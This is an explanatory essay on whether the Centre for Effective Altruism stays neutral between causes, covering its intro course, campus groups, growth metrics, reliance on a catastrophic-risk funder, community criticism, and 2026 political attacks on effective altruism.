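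The course doesn't seem to have changed much since 2024. CEA's descriptions of the first three weeks in *Learn the core ideas of Effective Altruism*, which advertised the spring 2025 course, were almost the same as they are now. CEA's *Intro to effective altruism* listing still gave the course's length as eight weeks in 2026. CEA does not appear to have announced a revision like the one MacAskill proposed in 2025. The outline has no obvious place for subjects such as AI character or AI-enabled coups, except in the time that weeks 7 and 8 give to less common causes.

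CEA has added other courses alongside this one. In 2026 it offered an in-depth program for people who have finished the introduction, a bootcamp for people who want to change careers, and a reading group on *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk. The number of people finishing its online courses rose from 561 in 2024 to 769 in 2025.

### University groups and the timing argument

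Local groups choose much of their own program, and Robinson says only that CEA supports groups whose members favor a variety of causes. At universities, the balance between causes now depends partly on which groups exist. MacAskill wrote in 2025 that, as he understood it, AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on campus, though he said he didn't know the details of local groups. Nobody seems to have published counts of the EA groups that have closed or the members who moved to AI safety groups, so the evidence for displacement is mostly the impressions of well-connected people.

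CEA has tried to rebuild EA groups through a pilot program at selected universities. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) reported that it had revived several groups, including the one at Stanford. Attendance at the pilot groups' introductory events rose from 205 people in 2024 to 638 in 2025. The number of people finishing an introductory course rose from 113 to 235, and the number of highly engaged members rose from 36 to 84. CEA's table lists the last two increases as 209% and 233%, but the increases are actually 108% and 133%.

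These are big increases from a low base, and they suggest that students will still join a general EA group if somebody organizes it well. But they come only from groups that CEA chose to help, so EA groups elsewhere could be losing students to AI safety groups.

MacAskill thinks the shift towards AI safety groups is probably a mistake, at least in its extent, partly because of timing. If a typical group member is 20 and needs three years before contributing much to AI safety, a student recruited in 2025 will start contributing in 2028 at best. That leaves only a few years of useful work on MacAskill's median forecast for advanced AI, and almost none if AI arrives sooner, which is when he thinks extra technical researchers would matter most.

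Some of the neglected areas that MacAskill wants EA to take up would still need people after the question of whether humans can control AI is settled. He thinks an AI takeover is less likely if progress is slow, which would make these areas relatively more important. He adds that students have time for strange new ideas, so universities are a good place to find people for fields that barely exist yet.

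He said the argument wasn't yet conclusive but would get stronger over the next couple of years. He assumed a three-year delay, so a student who joined a group in autumn 2026 would start contributing in about 2029, but some students will be useful sooner. The argument is also about which subjects students should learn, so an AI safety group could answer it by teaching those subjects.

MacAskill considers it a strong counterargument that recruiting for AI safety is booming, and that a campus with an EA group instead of an AI safety group misses out on this. He therefore thinks the right choice depends on the university. Where possible, he would have both kinds of group, with shared events on preparing for AGI, and he wants AI safety groups to cover more of the neglected areas. Having both groups would preserve a way into EA for students who don't start with an interest in AI, but it would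 need two sets of organizers, which a small university may not have.

### What the growth of 2025 can show

CEA calculated its growth of 20–25% in 2025, well above target, by sorting people into tiers according to how involved they are.

| Tier | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trying EA out, for example by attending an introductory event | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Engaging repeatedly, for example by finishing a course | 8,000 | 10,000 |
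| Starting to act on EA ideas, measured mainly by EA Global attendance | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Making significant contributions, measured by jobs | about 2,250 | about 2,700 |

Attendance at EA Global rose by 28%, to 2,943, while the number of people logging in to the EA Forum rose by only 1%. The figures for jobs are less certain because a problem with a data supplier cut off the data in November.

CEA spent $20.5 million on its operations, up 0.4%, excluding EA Funds and an Oxford office that both joined CEA during the year. Including them, spending rose by 7% to $21.8 million. CEA concluded that its cost-effectiveness had probably increased substantially, which is plausible if the new participants are as likely as earlier ones to do something useful.

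The results are good evidence that a multi-cause organization can still attract people after FTX and during an AI boom, but they aren't evidence that it does more good than an AI-focused one would with the same money. AI safety recruiting was also growing quickly, and CEA's figures don't include a comparison with it. The figures also don't show which causes the newcomers care about. If most came because they were worried about AI, the growth would be weak evidence that EA's principles appeal to people, and some of the newcomers might have joined an AI safety group anyway.

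The tiers also mostly count participation. Only the last is meant to measure what people go on to do, and it leaves out donations and useful jobs that are hard to identify as useful. CEA hired Rory Fenton in January 2026 to improve its evaluation. A month later he told a Forum user that measuring CEA's effect on careers and donations was a top priority, but that he was still in "learning mode". For 2026 CEA set a growth target of 10–15% for each tier, again without separate targets for any cause.

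## Do CEA's funding and choice of advisers fit its multi-cause claim?

Robinson said three things influence how much attention CEA gives each cause: what its staff think, what its funders want, and what people who have studied the question conclude. He said that all three favor existential risk, and that CEA has an incentive, as well as its own reasons, to put existential risk first when it must choose between causes.

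Robinson acknowledged that most of CEA's funding in 2024 came from Open Philanthropy's team for Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, which works mainly on risks from new technologies. He didn't think CEA had to share its funder's exact priorities, but he would probably feel it was wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare, because the donors meant it for something else. CEA also has to show progress on measures its funders care about if it wants more grants.

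This limits CEA's neutrality in practice. On this budget, it can welcome animal advocates to a general conference, but it would probably need another donor to hold a conference specifically for them. CEA held an EA Global on catastrophic risks in 2024 partly because its funders liked the idea.

CEA defers to outsiders because it has little in-house expertise in comparing causes. It has listened to people in key roles at EA organizations and to specialists in particular causes. Robinson felt "significant ambivalence" about this deference. Deferring to well-informed people can be suitably humble, but it can also create an echo chamber.

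### The feedback loop

His example was the Meta Coordination Forum. Suppose a survey of the people there finds that most put existential risk first. CEA could treat the result as expert advice and give existential risk more space in its programs. Whoever draws up the next guest list could also take it as a reason to invite more people who work on existential risk. The next survey would show more support for existential risk, even if nobody had changed their mind.

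Robinson described this as a worry and gave no evidence that it had happened. Testing it would require several years of guest lists and survey results, which CEA does not appear to have published. But the forum does influence CEA. When CEA was deciding whether EA should grow, it interviewed people it considered key, held discussions before and at the forum, and then reported a consensus in favor of higher growth.

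Robinson thought it wasn't essential to settle how much weight the experts should get, because the other influences pointed the same way. A Forum user gave a good reason to doubt this. What CEA can get funded affects who wants to work there, and the staff then choose which experts to believe. If so, agreement between funders, staff and experts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the funders may have helped produce it.

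### Why CEA doesn't follow the community's own ranking

CEA could instead survey EA's members and divide its attention among causes to match their views. Robinson rejected this because some members have thought about causes much more than others have, and because members' views tend to change as they stay involved. He also said CEA would be assuming that it exists only to serve the community, which he called CEA's "team, not its customers".

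A reader asked whether CEA might at least give weight to the views of members who had thought hard about causes. Robinson agreed that it should, as one piece of evidence among many, but he still worried about self-fulfilling prophecies. If EA organizations offer more events and paid jobs in one cause, people who favor it will find it easier to become deeply involved, and their views will then seem to confirm the organizations' original choice of cause.

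The reader replied that staff, donors and selected experts probably hold an even narrower range of views. That seems right, because if jobs and invitations shape what active members believe, they should shape the views of the people who get them at least as much. Robinson's worry is a reason to be careful with every group's opinion, so it gives CEA no particular reason to trust the smaller groups.

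Explaining later what he had meant by "team", he said that those CEA ultimately wants to help include children who would otherwise die of malaria, people whom a catastrophe might kill, and caged chickens. CEA therefore judges its events mainly by how many useful career changes they produce, and it has cut back on meals and snacks to save money. A member of the Forum team gave another example, the site's 2023 redesign, which established users mostly disliked but new users overwhelmingly liked.

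These are reasonable decisions, but they're mostly about comfort and convenience. One critic objected that Robinson made the community's complaints sound selfish when many were about how to do good. A request for more sessions on malaria, for example, is about how to do good rather than members' comfort.

### Who pays for CEA in 2026?

CEA does not appear to have published a breakdown of its funders for 2025 or 2026. The clearest evidence is Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism* grant listing, which includes $23,153,562 in general support from May 2024. CEA's total operating costs that year were about $20.4 million, but it isn't clear how many years the grant was meant to cover. Open Philanthropy classed this grant, and smaller ones of $322,536 and $710,042 for CEA's groups team, as Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building.

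In its strategy for 2025 and 2026, CEA called single points of failure in funding a huge risk to the community and listed diversifying its own funding among its tasks. Robinson and Howie reported no new major funder for CEA itself in their account of 2025. They were looking for a director of partnerships, but a key part of that job would be raising money for EA Funds, not for CEA's running costs. The Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. That makes the merged organization more varied, but donors give this money for animal charities, and CEA still depends on its main funder.

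Coefficient Giving therefore probably still pays for most of CEA's work. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that its leadership had been paying more attention to the possibility that AGI will arrive soon. CEA may come under more pressure to concentrate on AI, though nothing public shows that Coefficient Giving has asked it to.

In 2024, a Forum user asked CEA to publish its funding sources and explain how it weighs causes such as animal welfare against the long-term future. Robinson agreed that CEA should communicate more and said the main obstacle was staff time. Lack of staff time is a good explanation for slow replies to Forum comments, but a short table of funders wouldn't take long to make.

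### Can CEA speak for the whole movement?

The Forum user who worried about funders' influence on staff also feared that people could mistake funders' priorities for EA's conclusions. The importance of existential risk didn't change when Bankman-Fried started giving money away or when his fraud came out. The user wanted CEA to tell newcomers early on about the practical reasons for its balance between causes. They also thought that funders shouldn't judge community builders by which causes their members choose, and that anyone paying for existential-risk recruitment should call it that.

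Robinson's post partly provides the disclosure this user wanted, though a student on an introductory course may never see it. He also thought donors' influence on CEA had, if anything, weakened after recent changes at CEA and Open Philanthropy, but he was very unsure how things would turn out.

The same user earlier compared CEA to an imaginary Center for Medical Studies that gets about 80% of its money from a group interested only in cardiology. The center hires cardiologists, steers students towards cardiology and devotes one of its flagship medical conferences entirely to the heart. The user didn't object to any of that, but thought such a center shouldn't use a name that suggests a balanced view of medicine, and should make very clear that it doesn't speak for all doctors.

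CEA has since ruled out changing its name, and Robinson does not appear to have answered the comparison directly. The comparison describes CEA's funding quite accurately, but it is a little unfair about content, because CEA gives a lot of space to topics that every cause shares and lets people post about any cause on its Forum. CEA could answer much of the objection without a new name by explaining its funding wherever it introduces people to EA.

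Some critics of Robinson's "team" remark said that CEA owes its influence to the community. One of them, who helps run the discussion site LessWrong, was in charge of EA Global for roughly its first two years. He recalled that CEA relied heavily on its position as the community's coordinator to set up the conference. CEA took over an earlier event, the EA Summit, from another organization because both organizations thought EA needed one central annual gathering. In his view, CEA accepted duties to the community along with the role of coordinator.

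The user with the cardiology analogy took a more moderate view. They argued that anyone can organize a conference, so CEA should be fairly free to choose its own speakers and topics, provided it cooperates with people who want to hold other events in the same city that week. But a university can usually support only one healthy EA group, and there is little point in having several competing forums, so CEA owes the community more of a say in both. This seems sensible, although the user partly conceded the point about conferences after hearing the history.

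Another complaint was that the principles are too vague to predict what CEA will do. Robinson answered with examples of projects that follow one principle but not another. He thought the Gates Foundation's work on American schools was sensitive to scale but not impartial. It uses data to help as many students as possible, but probably concentrates on the United States because Gates lives there. Animal shelters care about many species, but their money could help far more animals if spent on campaigns aimed at companies.

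His examples show that the principles exclude some things, but none of EA's main causes. Outsiders therefore have to look at CEA's funders and advisers to predict how it will divide its attention among those causes.

### Growth, brand and open inquiry

In *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* (May 2026), hbesceli supports principles-first stewardship but thinks CEA is practicing something else. hbesceli, the former CEA employee who regretted judging local groups by their members' jobs, worked there from 2016 to 2021 and returned from 2025 until March 2026 to manage grants for the EA Infrastructure Fund.

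The post argues that a recruitment funnel requires deciding in advance where people should end up. If CEA measures success by how many people move into recognized careers, then "How can I do the most good?" already has an approved answer. It adds that growth makes the community more uniform, because people who already agree with EA's usual conclusions are easier to attract, while those who accept the principles but doubt the conclusions drift away. hbesceli credits CEA with resisting this through its admissions policy and its support for several causes, but thinks such measures only reduce the problem without fixing its cause.

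The complaint about CEA's brand work is simpler. CEA wants "honest and positive messaging", and hbesceli asks what happens when something true about EA isn't positive. On this view FTX damaged trust as well as the brand, and partly deserved to, since EA's leaders had celebrated Bankman-Fried. Better publicity can't fix that. hbesceli proposes that CEA should:

- find out whether members and organizations actually apply EA principles, and what would help them do so;
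- judge success by the quality of EA's thinking more than by engagement figures;
- build a community that experienced members want to belong to before trying to expand it;
- aim to inform people about EA, including its faults, rather than persuade them;
- make EA more worthy of trust, and look for people who share its principles but not its usual assumptions.

The evidence for decline is mostly personal. hbesceli says that few of the long-standing members they know use the Forum and none belongs to a local group, and cites a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70% called EA an ideology. Another commenter cites the 2024 EA Survey, which found that overall satisfaction had stayed stable, though people who joined EA earlier were less satisfied. Someone else points out that the survey was too early to show the effects of CEA's growth strategy.

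The head of CEA's growth work replied only about growth and didn't address the argument about the brand. They mainly argued that a question helps no one unless someone acts on it, so CEA needs to measure whether people are doing useful things. They admitted that every measure can distort behavior, said that growing too little also has downsides, and asked for evidence of where CEA was harming the community.

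One commenter defended the funnel by comparing it to science teaching. A teacher can explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet and encourage students to become climate scientists while still teaching them to question things. The analogy works for well-tested claims, such as which malaria programs save lives cheaply, but much less well for ranking AI above malaria, since people who know the arguments well still disagree. hbesceli's worry applies most strongly to that ranking, because a growth target could reward organizers for presenting a disputed judgement as settled.

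The brand work drew criticism partly because CEA fell short of its plans. It had wanted seven communications staff by the end of 2025 but had three. CEA reported that public opinion of EA seemed to have stabilized, but said its own efforts probably hadn't made a measurable difference.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

A few months later, US officials with much larger audiences than CEA's were describing EA to the public. In September 2026 the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused EA of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology dangerous. Nolan and Forlini (2026) explained in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that many people in EA work on safety at the leading AI companies, and some of them think advanced AI could destroy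 humanity. President Trump's administration opposes AI regulation, and attacking EA was a way to discredit those fears before they led to new laws.

A White House memo also accused EA of putting "shrimp over families", according to the AFP article that eNCA carried. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, said that groups tied to EA belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher rules.

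Williams (2026) criticised EA from the opposite side in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that EA had become too closely tied to AI companies and was too willing to leave the future to AI. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, for example, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in EA who also works at the company. Her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, was prominent in EA's early days but now distances himself from the movement.

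One commenter on hbesceli's post had already worried that EA would end up mainly as a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic. Another replied that jobs there were a tiny fraction of those 80,000 Hours recommends, and that many people in EA hoped Anthropic's staff would give their wealth to global health, animals and pandemic prevention. If that money arrives, CEA could become less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but it might also acquire donors whose fortunes depend on one AI company, which would be awkward for an organization that wants people to trust its judgement about AI.

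In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) defended the movement from inside. She wrote that a loud minority who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 50% was shaping EA's image, while most AI safety people she knew worked on narrower problems such as cybersecurity and computer chips. She also thought AI safety was becoming a separate movement, with its own ways of recruiting people who had never cared about EA. If she is right, officials who treat EA and AI safety as the same thing are increasingly out of date.

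Robinson saw the attention as a chance to explain EA. He told AFP in November that AI safety gets the most emphasis but isn't all of EA, and that global health and development had received "much more money than AI" for many years.

### Does global health get more money?

Robinson is probably right, but the available figures don't allow a full comparison. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 and didn't split the total by cause in its annual letter. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. These figures exclude AI policy and other AI work, so its total for AI was higher.

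In global health, GiveWell announced that Coefficient Giving had set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. That is only slightly more than the previous year's technical AI safety grants, but the figure excludes Coefficient Giving's other global health work and GiveWell's funding from other donors.

*USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, an article by the head of a charity that GiveWell has funded, discusses a much larger grant of $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. It is unclear how many years the grant covers or whether it includes the $175 million. Even so, $1 billion would pay for more than six years of technical AI safety grants at the 2025 rate.

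The gap could narrow, since technical AI safety grants more than tripled in a year. But Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

Robinson's figure is a good reply to officials who think EA is only about AI. It doesn't answer the cardiology objection, because donors can fund malaria nets through GiveWell's charities without going through CEA. EA as a whole can spend more on global health while CEA, which introduces people to EA, depends mainly on a funder of work on catastrophic risks.
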